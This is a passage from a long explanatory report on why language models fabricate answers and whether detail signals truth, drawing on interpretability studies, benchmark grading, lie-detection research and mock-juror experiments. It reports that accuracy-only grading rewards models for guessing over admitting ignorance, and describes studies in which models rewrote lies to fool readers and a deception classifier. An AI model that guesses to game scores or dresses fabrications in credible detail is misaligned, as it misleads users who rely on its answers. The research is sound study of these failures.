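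Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, called the work "entirely theoretical". Miao and Kearns tested the central relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), using small models and artificial data in which they controlled how many facts appeared only once. Hallucination increased with the number of such facts, as the theory predicts. The result is good evidence that the relationship exists, but much weaker evidence of how strong it is in a commercial chatbot.

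### A familiar name and a missing fact

Developers train chat models to decline some questions they can't answer, so a model that lacks a fact doesn't always make one up. Whether it declines seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the name in the question.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this recognition inside Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They dropped the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

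Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. The "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features were active more often, as expected.

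The researchers also tested how changing these features affected the model's answers. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest model refuse almost every time, while removing that feature's influence made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature.

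These experiments give stronger evidence that the "unknown" feature causes refusals than that the "known" feature causes fabrication. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall. The changes were also about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, although the experiments compared them with equally large changes to random features. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

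Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Features that lead to a refusal are active by default when the model acts as an assistant, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, it declines because the refusal features stay active. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model answered the question about Batkin.

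One example from Lindsey and colleagues closely resembles the invented reply. They asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that three other people wrote. The model declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study. They suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper he had written.

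A model can recognise a name without having the requested fact. In the Gemma study, a name counted as "known" if the model could give two facts about it, but the model might still lack many others. Recognising a name without having the fact could also explain why, in HalluHard, models fabricated more about obscure real things than about invented ones. But neither team measured how often recognition leads to fabrication in ordinary use, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

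### After the first error

A language model continues from the text it has already written, including its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues studied this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), using yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a large number is prime. ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually answered first and explained afterwards. A model that wrongly said a number was not prime might then give false factors for it.

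The researchers then showed each model its own false supporting statements separately. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so both had written many statements that they could identify as false in another setting. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

The models are old, and a model can check each supporting statement in these questions by calculation, which isn't true of most factual questions. Later evidence points the same way. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a difficult calculation along with a suggested answer, they traced it working backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate step that would produce it. The error came from the user rather than the model's own text, but the model again fitted its explanation to a conclusion it already had. In HalluHard, some of the false references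 from a model's first answer reappeared in later turns.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can avoid committing to an answer too early. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten separate attempts, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, correctly answered 1. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of committing early.

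When a model fits later text to an error, it can add accurate details as well as false ones. Suppose the invented reply had gone on to describe its first author, Amos Tversky, as a Stanford psychologist who worked closely with Daniel Kahneman. A reader who looked up either detail would find that it was true, but neither shows who wrote the paper. Models learn many facts about famous people, so a model that wrongly names one has many accurate details to add.

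### Grading that rewards a specific guess

Further training could teach a model to stop when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing instead, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know". Under this rule, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

If a model has learned the answers to 600 of the 1,000 questions on a test and declines to answer the rest, it scores 60%. If it guesses instead and 15% of its guesses are right, it scores 66% and gives 340 false answers. A developer choosing between the two versions by accuracy would pick the one that guesses.

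Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine are graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications. Many of the ten test mathematics, coding or reasoning, where there is less reason to discourage an attempt. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, made this distinction when it introduced its own test of factual knowledge, noting that a failed attempt at coding can be useful but a made-up fact is not.

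Their proposed remedy is to print a confidence threshold, $t$, in the question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model whose answer has a probability $q$ of being right, answering pays when

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is the same as $q > t$. A threshold of 50% makes an error cost one point, and a threshold of 90% makes it cost nine. (At 75% the penalty should be three points, although the paper gives it as two.) Vempala (2026), in the abstract of another talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls tests with published penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

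The argument shows which behavior earns a model the highest score, but not how much of the fabrication in current models comes from developers' pursuit of such scores. Training on human approval may also encourage guessing if raters like specific answers. To establish the effect of grading, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models under different grading rules and compare them.

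### How often current models guess

Current models differ greatly in how often they give a false answer in place of admitting that they don't have one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. It defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

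The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. Because it excludes correct answers, it is not the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

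A model can have a high rate and still give few false answers overall. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, the model answered 12% of the questions incorrectly, or about one in eight. Those errors make up 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, which is a rate close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, which shows that a model can score well on this measure without knowing much.

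Other definitions give very different figures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Comparing either figure with the 59% requires checking what each one counts.

An incorrect answer may also reflect a misconception that the model has learned thoroughly, and the formula can't distinguish that from a guess. Still, the gap between 59% and 4% is too wide to be a necessary consequence of how language models work. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate was 38 percentage points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro.

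Grading has also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in the company's overall index and the absence of hallucination another 5%. If only accuracy counted, a guess with any chance of being right would raise a model's score on average. With the combined score, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines the others would benefit from one more guess only if it had a better than 56% chance of being right.

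### A coarser answer

Instead of guessing an exact answer or declining to answer, a model can give a less specific answer that is more likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A model unsure of the day might still have been able to give the season, but the requested format didn't allow that answer, and a grader looking for an exact match would have given it no credit.

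Standard tests of a model's knowledge often accept only one level of detail, although "4 August 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to "When was Barack Obama born?" In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva gave each question a series of acceptable answers, from specific to general, and scored models separately for accuracy and informativeness. The models usually gave a specific answer, which was often wrong.

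They then sampled several responses from the model and had it combine them into one answer that fitted what the samples had in common. If the samples give three different days in 1961, for example, the combined answer can be "1961". When answers were scored against the full range of acceptable answers, this method raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for rarer subjects. The models had often learned something true about the subject but gave a more specific answer than that knowledge could support.

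Jiang and colleagues later developed a method that lets a user set the balance between accuracy and specificity, and they trained models to rewrite their claims to match. This control is necessary because a grader that gave full credit to any true answer would encourage very vague ones. For example, a model might have a 20% chance of giving the right date of birth, a 60% chance of giving the right year and a 92% chance of giving the right decade. An even vaguer answer, such as "the last thousand years", would be more likely to be true than any of these. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful answer that meets a stated confidence threshold. This model should therefore give the year at a threshold of 50% and the decade at 90%.

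Less specific answers would make it easier to separate the accurate part of a reply from the rest. A model that wrote "a psychology paper from the mid-1990s" would omit some accurate detail, but also the false author names.

### Where the errors should fall

Together, these causes should concentrate errors in details that are rare in the training text and have many possible values, such as an exact title, a day of birth or the name of a minor author. The layout, subject area, well-known names and the facts that usually accompany them should be right more often.

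Researchers have tested the role of rarity most directly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in a large set and found that models answered more accurately when there were more relevant documents. The larger gains for rare subjects in the experiments by Yona and colleagues are consistent with this finding.

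The evidence that the rest of the answer stays accurate is less consistent. The mixed references in computing education fit the prediction, but the researchers had searched for that pattern. Most of the false references at NeurIPS were properly formatted but did not match any real paper, so the prediction holds better for a reference's form than for its content.

When a model can search the web, a paper's rarity in the training text should matter less for the reference, because the model can copy an accurate title and list of authors from a search result. It still has to read the source and state its contents correctly. This may be why most of the failed claims in answers to HalluHard's research questions had a correct reference when the models could search.

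A more direct test would use a model whose training text is public. An experimenter could ask it for complete records, count how often each part of each record occurs in that text, and check whether the errors fall in the rarest parts. The comparison would have to account for lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random would get the month of a birthday right about one time in 12, but both the month and day right only about one time in 365.

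## Is detail a sign of truth when people speak?

A language model can give a false answer as much detail as a true one, but people who lie may find this harder. Someone who invents an alibi has to make up what they saw and where they went, and the police may check it. Psychologists have studied for decades whether lies therefore contain less detail than true accounts. Their results help explain when a listener can reasonably trust a speaker for giving detail, and why this may not work with a chatbot.

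### Memory, effort and the risk of a check

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued in 1981 that memories of real events differ from memories of imagined ones. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues explain in *Verbal Lie Detection* (2022) that people take in a real event through their senses, so their memory of it tends to include sights, sounds and smells, as well as where things were and the order in which they happened. Memories of imagined events contain more traces of thinking, such as "I must have worn a coat, because the night was cold." Psychologists call the ability to tell the two kinds of memory apart "reality monitoring". Lie-detection researchers use the same name for a method that scores a statement on its sensory, spatial and temporal detail.

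Inventing detail also takes effort. This is the main idea behind criteria-based content analysis, which grew out of Swedish and German work on children's testimony in sexual abuse cases. An expert checks a statement for 19 features, including the total amount of detail, references to places and times, and unexpected complications. The method assumes that liars find most of these features too difficult to make up and avoid others, such as correcting themselves unprompted, because they think they sound suspicious.

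Liars want to sound detailed, but an investigator can check a detail and expose them. According to the verifiability approach of Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, liars therefore prefer details that nobody can check. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, give the example of a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen during a burglary. If she had said she was on the number 25 bus, the police could have looked for witnesses.

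Some experiments test whether liars hold back detail out of caution even when they are able to give it. In one that Vrij and colleagues describe, all participants carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewer never asked about the purpose, so the liars could answer every question truthfully from memory. They still gave fewer details than the truth tellers.

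### How strong is the cue?

*The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis in which truth tellers gave more details than liars, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.55. Psychologists often use Cohen's *d* to measure a cue. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within each group, and it is on the same scale as the discriminability measure $d'$.

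If the amount of detail follows a bell curve both in true statements and in lies, a randomly chosen true statement would contain more detail than a randomly chosen lie about 65% of the time. A listener who accepted only statements above the midpoint between the two averages would be right 61% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a statement above the midpoint would be about 1.55, enough to raise the listener's belief that it is true from 50% to 61%.

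With adults, Vrij and colleagues give *d* = 0.55 for the total scores from both reality monitoring and criteria-based content analysis. With children, the total score from criteria-based content analysis has an effect of 0.78. The effect for verifiable details is 0.42, but it rises to 0.80 when interviewers ask people to include details that an investigator can check, which truth tellers can do more easily than liars.

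Without such methods, people detect lies only slightly better than they would by guessing. *Accuracy of deception judgments*, a 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, is the usual source for the figure of 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found that people tend to regard those they are talking to as honest, which suggests that people need little evidence to judge someone honest.

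These effects are too small for judging individual cases. Brennen and Magnussen give an example for criteria-based content analysis, using a high estimate of its accuracy. A threshold set to catch 95% of lies would also label 75% of true statements as lies. If the threshold were set to mislabel only 1% of true statements, it would catch fewer than 9% of lies. They also note that many studies of verifiable detail were small, and that the researchers who developed that method co-wrote many of the studies with the largest effects.

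Brennen and Magnussen also cite a simulation by Luke, which showed that a slight bias towards publishing positive results could produce most of the literature on lie detection even if no cue worked. But Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, point out that detail was the one exception in Luke's analysis. In *Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths*, a re-analysis of 53 true and 42 perjured testimonies from real courts, the only individual criteria that reliably separated the two groups were how detailed the testimony was and whether it contained extraordinary details.

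### Judging detail and nothing else

If detail is the best cue, people might do better by ignoring everything else. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in nine studies, reported in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. In Studies 1 to 3, judges read handwritten statements about 15 minutes on a university campus. Half the writers described what they had really done. The others had just taken an exam paper in a staged theft and pretended to have been there as ordinary students. Some judges rated how truthful each statement was, using any cue they liked. Others, who didn't know the study was about lying, rated only how detailed it was or only how easily someone could verify it.

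Study 4 used transcripts of German interviews about a search for a woman named Michelle at a bus stop. Only the truth tellers had gone to look for her. The later studies varied the instructions, the setting and the cue. In the table, *d* measures how far apart the ratings of true and false statements were.

| Study | Judges | Judging by detail or verifiability | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | Verifiability: *d* = 0.89 | Any cue: 0.10 |
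| 2 and 3 | 338 | Detail: 1.11; verifiability: 1.05 | Any cue: 0.06 |
| 4 | 192 | Detail: 0.75 | Any cue: 0.01 |
| 5 | 150 | Detail, told that some statements were lies: 0.97 | Detail, not told: 1.02 |
| 6 | 4 | Detail, in live interviews: 1.86 | None |
| 7 | 171 | Detail, from videos: 1.73 | Averted gaze: 0.21 |
| 8 | 146 | Detail: 58.93% correct | Four cues: 54.26% |
| 9 | 405 | Detail: 66.41% correct | Four cues: 59.14% |

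In Studies 1 to 4, judges who could use any cue barely told lies from truths, even though they could win money for accuracy. Judges who rated only detail or verifiability told them apart clearly.

Most of these values of *d* are not comparable with the 0.55 from the meta-analysis, because Verschuere and colleagues calculated them from each judge's average rating of several true and several false statements, which removes much of the variation between statements. In Studies 2 and 3 they also pooled the ratings of all the judges who had read a statement. A threshold on the pooled ratings of detail classified 65% to 70% of statements correctly, compared with 50% to 52% for the pooled ratings of truthfulness. Because these percentages measure the accuracy of a group, the results for individual judges in Studies 8 and 9 are a better guide to what one person can do.

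In Study 6, four interviewers questioned 44 people and followed the rule of believing anyone whose account scored at least six out of ten for detail. They correctly classified 91% of the truth tellers and 67% of the liars. This gives a $d'$ of about 1.8 and a $c$ of about −0.45, so the interviewers distinguished the groups well but leaned towards belief. A different threshold would have changed that balance. Brennen and Magnussen warn that judges who see many statements learn what counts as detailed within that set, whereas a police officer often has only one account and nothing to compare it with.

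In Studies 1 to 4, the judges who rated detail found the true statements richer, but the judges who rated truthfulness hardly believed them more than the false ones. Detail may therefore not always convince people, although Vrij and colleagues write that listeners are more likely to believe an account that seems rich in detail. The judges who rated truthfulness may have given detail little weight, or other cues may have cancelled out its effect. Experiments with mock jurors test the effect of detail on belief more directly, because they vary the detail in testimony.

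Verschuere and colleagues concluded from Studies 8 and 9 that relying on one good cue, detail, works better than combining it with emotion, unexpected complications and admitted memory lapses. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 new participants. Judges who used detail alone with an explicit decision rule, as in Study 9, were right 67% of the time, compared with 64.2% for judges who used all four cues. Zickfeld and Elbæk count this as a successful replication, but the gap was less than half the original, and their Bayesian analysis gave almost no support for a difference. The Study 8 result did not replicate, as judges who used detail alone without the rule were right 62.4% of the time, slightly less often than the four-cue group.

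The replication gives more reason to doubt that ignoring other cues helps than to doubt that detail is useful. All three groups considered detail, and each was right more than 60% of the time.

Judges may also find it hard to rate detail without being influenced by other cues, such as gaze. Lob and colleagues first found that the detail rule raised accuracy from 52.6% to 60.9%. They then chose four videos of truth tellers who looked away from the interviewer and four of liars who held the interviewer's gaze, the reverse of what people expect. With these videos, judges who used the detail rule scored 59.5%, about the same as unguided judges (56.8%). With a set in which gaze gave no hint, judges who used the rule scored 83.5% and unguided judges 57.1%.

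Lob and colleagues attribute the drop to misleading gaze, but the gap in detail between true accounts and lies was also smaller in the misleading set. The original interviewers had rated the true accounts two points more detailed than the lies in that set and four points more detailed in the other. This smaller gap would probably have caused part of the drop even if the judges had not seen the speakers' gaze.

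### Lies that are mostly true

Many experiments compare a fully true account with a fully invented one, but in everyday life people often change only part of a true story. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked 1,042 people to write two accounts of something that had happened to them, one true and one with lies that would bring them some advantage. The participants then marked their own lies, which made up 32% of the words in the average deceptive account. They based 36% of the lies on things they had experienced and 34% on imagination alone.

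One person wrote two versions of a car accident, one of them meant to increase an insurance claim. In both, the writer collects a dog from its sitter and drives through heavy traffic, and an older driver ignores a stop sign and crashes into the car. The insurance version adds that the impact threw the writer's mother sideways, and that she badly hurt her leg while protecting the dog. This invented injury is as vivid as the true details around it. The invented reply about human estimates similarly placed false authors among accurate details.

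The best of several trained classifiers told the true accounts from the deceptive ones only 64% of the time. The deceptive accounts were slightly longer on average (145 words versus 132), which Loconte and Kleinberg suggest was a side effect of asking people to add false information.

Other research suggests that a partial lie can affect the rest of an account. The liars in the mission experiment gave less detail even though they could answer truthfully throughout. In Vrij, Leal and Deeb's *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, liars left something out but said only true things, and they included more general-knowledge details than truth tellers. This may be because people in an interview are guarded when they expect questions, while Loconte and Kleinberg's participants were writing online and nobody was going to question them.

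### Liars who know about the cue

Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that liars with more at stake might add detail to sound credible. A language model can now do this for them. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used 243 true stories about recent events and 262 false ones, whose writers had seen only a short summary of someone else's experience. Readers who rated the stories' detail could tell the true ones from the false ones (*d* = 0.30), but readers who judged truthfulness directly could not.

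This is far below the 0.97 from Study 5, although both figures come from readers who knew about the lies. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the truthful writers had forgotten some details, because the events were up to six months old. The summaries may also have made the false stories more like the true ones, and no interviewer had prompted the writers to say more.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, rewrite the false stories for readers who would treat detail as a sign of truth. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers gave the rewritten lies an average of 6.93 for detail and the unaltered true stories 6.87. The effect was now −0.04, so detail no longer separated the lies from the true stories. Length can't explain this, because the rewritten lies were shorter, averaging 242 words compared with about 360 for the true stories. When the model instead rewrote the same lies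 to fool a word-counting program, readers could still separate them from the true stories by detail (*d* = 0.36).

A reader who relied only on detail would therefore no longer have been able to tell true stories from false ones. Requiring more detail before believing a story would have ruled out about as many true stories as false ones. The readers did not know that a model had rewritten some of the stories, and a warning might have led them to look for cues other than detail.

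Details that someone will check are harder to fake. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the verifiability approach keeps working when both liars and truth tellers know about it, because truth tellers can supply checkable details and liars still risk exposure.

### Arguments are different from memories

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, question whether written text reveals deception at all. They collected German and English arguments in favour of various statements and asked the writers what they believed. They classed an argument as deceptive if the writer did not believe the statement, whether or not it was true. The usual linguistic cues, including sensory, spatial and temporal words, were almost unrelated to deception. Trained classifiers performed close to chance, and language models classified most of the texts as honest.

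Velutharambath and colleagues argue that earlier successes often came from how researchers collected particular datasets. In the other English datasets they examined, some cues were only weakly related to deception, and the useful cues differed between datasets.

These results show how narrow the evidence for the detail cue is. They are compatible with the theory of reality monitoring, because a person can argue for a claim without remembering an event, so the theory doesn't predict more sensory detail from someone who believes the claim. Verschuere and colleagues similarly limit their findings to cases where people describe past events and truth tellers are able and willing to give specifics. Most questions to a chatbot are requests for facts or explanations, so the answers are more like these arguments than like accounts of past events.

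### When detail costs nothing

The difficulties and risks that make detail informative in people don't apply to a language model, which writes a false page range by the same process as a true one and isn't deterred by the risk of exposure. A cautious human liar would avoid naming a journal, volume and page because a reader could look them up. The invented reply names all three. The mere presence of checkable details in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that it is true, and someone has to check them.

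Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared how people and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, disguise statements. Both rewrote autobiographical stories to make a trained classifier change its verdict from lie to truth or the reverse. They had up to ten attempts at each story and saw the classifier's response after each one. The comparison covers 223 stories rewritten by people and 278 rewritten by the model.

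| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that the classifier came to accept as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that it came to reject as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Change in reality-monitoring score, lie to truth | +0.81 | +2.26 |
| Change in reality-monitoring score, truth to lie | −2.96 | +2.57 |

People raised the reality-monitoring score when they wanted a story to seem true and lowered it when they wanted it to seem false. The model raised it in both cases, making the wording more like that of remembered experience. Even when the researchers asked only for a paraphrase, without mentioning deception, the classifier accepted 35.4% of the lies after one rewrite.

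Some of that figure may reflect the choice of stories, since Pfründer and colleagues used only those that the classifier had originally judged correctly and with high confidence. They also tested just one classifier. The reality-monitoring score is the number of perceptual words minus the number of words about thinking, so it can rise without a story becoming more specific. In one published example, the model's version of a breakfast outing left out the time of day given in the original. The experiment is good evidence that a model's style does not follow the human pattern, but it did not measure how many exact details the model added.

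The cue also depends on the speaker remembering the event. A model has no experience of reading an article or visiting a place, though training gives it more reliable information about some subjects than others. It also doesn't always keep track of where information in a conversation came from. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) reports a test of six open-weight models using word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. When asked later who had supplied each word, the models were right for 66% of the user's words but only 48% of their own, where guessing would give 50%.

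Without feedback on their answers, the models did better on the user's words (76%) than on their own (38%), so they often credited the user with words they had invented. The task tested older models on the source of words in a conversation, not on facts from training. But the result shows that a model can lose track of what it made up, even when the record is still in the text it is processing.

Nearly all the research on detail also compares honest people with people who know they are lying, whereas an AI fabrication may be more like a sincere mistake. Someone who is sincerely wrong has no reason to keep a story simple or avoid checkable details.

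Detail may still carry some information in a model's answers. But if a model's true and false answers are equally detailed, a reader who applied the human likelihood ratio of 1.55 would raise a 50% belief to 61% when it should stay at 50%. Detail would become informative if a model gave exact dates and names only when it had learned them, and otherwise gave a less specific answer, as in the experiments by Yona and colleagues. Its value would then depend on how developers had trained the model, which a reader could not judge from the answer alone.

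## Are people more easily persuaded by a detailed claim?

In the lie-detection experiments, true statements contained more detail than false ones, but people who could use any cue to judge truthfulness were only slightly more likely to believe the true ones. The statements also differed in many other ways, so the experiments couldn't isolate the effect of detail on belief. In the 1980s, psychologists tested that effect by adding detail to eyewitness testimony and keeping the rest the same.

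### Trivial details in court

Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, had mock jurors read about court cases in which eyewitnesses contradicted each other. In a robbery and murder case, one version of a store clerk's testimony for the prosecution said the killer took Kleenex, Tylenol and a six-pack of Diet Pepsi before the shooting. The other version mentioned only "a few store items". According to Simon (2011), in *The Limited Diagnosticity of Criminal Trials*, the added detail raised the testimony's believability from 40 to 54 on a 100-point scale and the conviction rate from 11% to 29%.

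Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* summarises a second pair of experiments, which the two psychologists published in 1989. In one, college students read a case in which the prosecution's witness identified the defendant as the culprit and the defence's witness said it was someone else. The culprit had dropped some goods from the store. The defence witness described these either as "a few store items" or as "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". The prosecution witness always said "a few store items", but in one version a questioner also asked her what they were, and she said she could not remember.

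When she admitted this, 47% of the students voted guilty if the defence witness had been vague and only 6% if the defence witness had named the sweets and the drink. When nobody asked her, the detail had no statistically significant effect.

Bell's explanation is that the students drew a conclusion about memory. A witness who remembers the groceries seems likely to remember the face too, and the other witness's memory looks worse by comparison when she admits she can't remember them. If nobody asks her, she may remember the items but not have mentioned them. The detail should have worked in both versions if the students had only found Milk Duds vivid. The students did rate the defence witness's memory for the culprit's face as better in the detailed version, and some of the jurors in the 1988 study gave the same reason for their verdicts. The admission alone wasn't enough, since nearly half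 the students still voted guilty when both witnesses were vague.

This inference is unreliable. Wells and Leippe found in 1981 that witnesses who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately. Simon cites a later study that found a correlation of −0.21 between the number of such details a witness remembered and the accuracy of the identification, and a field study in Tokyo that found no relationship. A witness who is looking at the groceries has less attention left for the face. People also store different parts of an event separately, so a witness's memory of the Diet Pepsi is weak evidence about anything else they saw. Likewise, the accurate page numbers in the invented reply about human estimates are weak evidence for the rest of that reply.

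These experiments show that detail changed whom the jurors believed. They cannot show whether it made jurors worse at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, because an invented court case has no correct verdict.

### When trivial details fail

Later results are mixed. Bell and Jones ran four studies in 1994 on whether minor details make a person seem more honest, and found no significant effect in any of them. Simon also lists a 1993 study by Pickel as contrary evidence.

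The four studies of honesty don't directly contradict the explanation based on memory, because a juror can think a witness remembers well without thinking she is more honest than the opposing witness, and an honest witness can have a poor memory. But the studies do count against the broader idea that small details make people more believable.

*The Influence of Perceived Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses* (Jones, 1994), a master's thesis, tested the memory explanation more closely by independently varying the amount of trivial detail, the strength of the witness's memory and the witness's confidence. Detail affected neither judgments of guilt nor ratings of the witness's accuracy, competence and consistency. Strong memory and high confidence did matter when the witness had both. Perhaps detail had no effect because jurors already knew how good the witness's memory was and didn't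 need to infer it from trivial details. The thesis's author has the same surname and initials as Bell's co-author, so the thesis may overlap with the four studies of honesty, and it's safer not to count it as a separate failure to find an effect.

### Facts that only the culprit should know

Simon describes a review of false confessions made by people whom DNA evidence later cleared. In 36 of the 38 cases with trial transcripts, the innocent defendant had given a detailed account of the crime. In 19 of them, the prosecutor stressed that the details were not public and that only the real culprit could have known them. The police had most probably told the defendants these details during questioning, deliberately or by accident, although detectives denied doing so in 27 of the cases.

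Like the invented reply, these confessions surrounded a false central claim with accurate details. The jurors' reasoning was better than the reasoning about Milk Duds, because someone who knows a secret must have learned it somewhere. It failed because the defendants could have learned it without committing the crime. Simon helped run a survey that asked 650 people how strongly knowledge of non-public facts indicates involvement in a crime, and the median rating was 9 on a scale from 1 to 11. The review can't show how many of the defendants would have gone free if their confessions had been vague.

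### Seeming to know the subject

Readers may also take specific statements as a sign of expertise. Bower, Han and colleagues tested this in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (2024), using pictures from 30 categories, such as cartoons, basketball and classic rock. They asked 100 people to describe pictures from four categories each and to answer 30 multiple-choice questions on each category. A separate group of 160 evaluators compared two writers' descriptions of the same pictures and guessed which writer had scored higher.

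Raters counted the specific statements in each description and checked whether they were true. One person described a photograph as "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park", which contains one true statement and one false one, because Michael Crichton wrote that book.

Writers who knew more gave more specifics. Those who scored above 90% averaged 1.68 specific statements per description, compared with 0.55 for those who scored below 50%. The evaluators chose the more knowledgeable writer 65% of the time after one description from each and 74% after twelve, so trusting specifics worked fairly well in this setting.

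They had more trouble with false specifics. Bower and colleagues fitted a model to the evaluators' choices in which each specific statement raises the log-odds that an evaluator picks its writer by 0.32. A false statement also carries a penalty that depends on $\theta$, the evaluator's own score on the questions, so its total effect is

$$0.32 - 0.36\,\theta$$

The first three rows of the table show these effects as changes in the odds that an evaluator picks the writer. The last row comes from a similar model that predicts which writer actually had the higher score.

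| | One more true statement | One more false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who scored 50% | +38% | +15% |
| Evaluator who scored 75% | +38% | +5% |
| Evaluator who scored 90% | +38% | About 0 |
| Odds that the writer really knew more | +25% | −4% |

Evaluators who knew little about the subject gave writers credit for false statements, even though such statements were a very weak sign of ignorance. Evaluators who knew a lot gave no credit for false statements but hardly penalized them.

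This is the clearest support for the idea that people infer expertise from detail, but it has limits. Bower and colleagues used whatever the writers had produced instead of adding false details, and only 14% of the specific statements were false. The evaluators also judged how much the writers knew, not whether any particular statement was true. People presumably believe more of what a writer says if they think the writer is an expert, but the experiment didn't test that.

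### How a longer story can seem more probable

Detail can affect judgment even when there is no witness or writer to assess. Tversky and Kahneman, whom the invented reply wrongly credits, gave the best-known demonstration in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% of respondents chose the second, according to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011).

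That answer breaks a basic rule of probability. With $T$ for "bank teller" and $F$ for "active feminist",

$$P(T \text{ and } F) = P(T) \times P(F \mid T) \le P(T)$$

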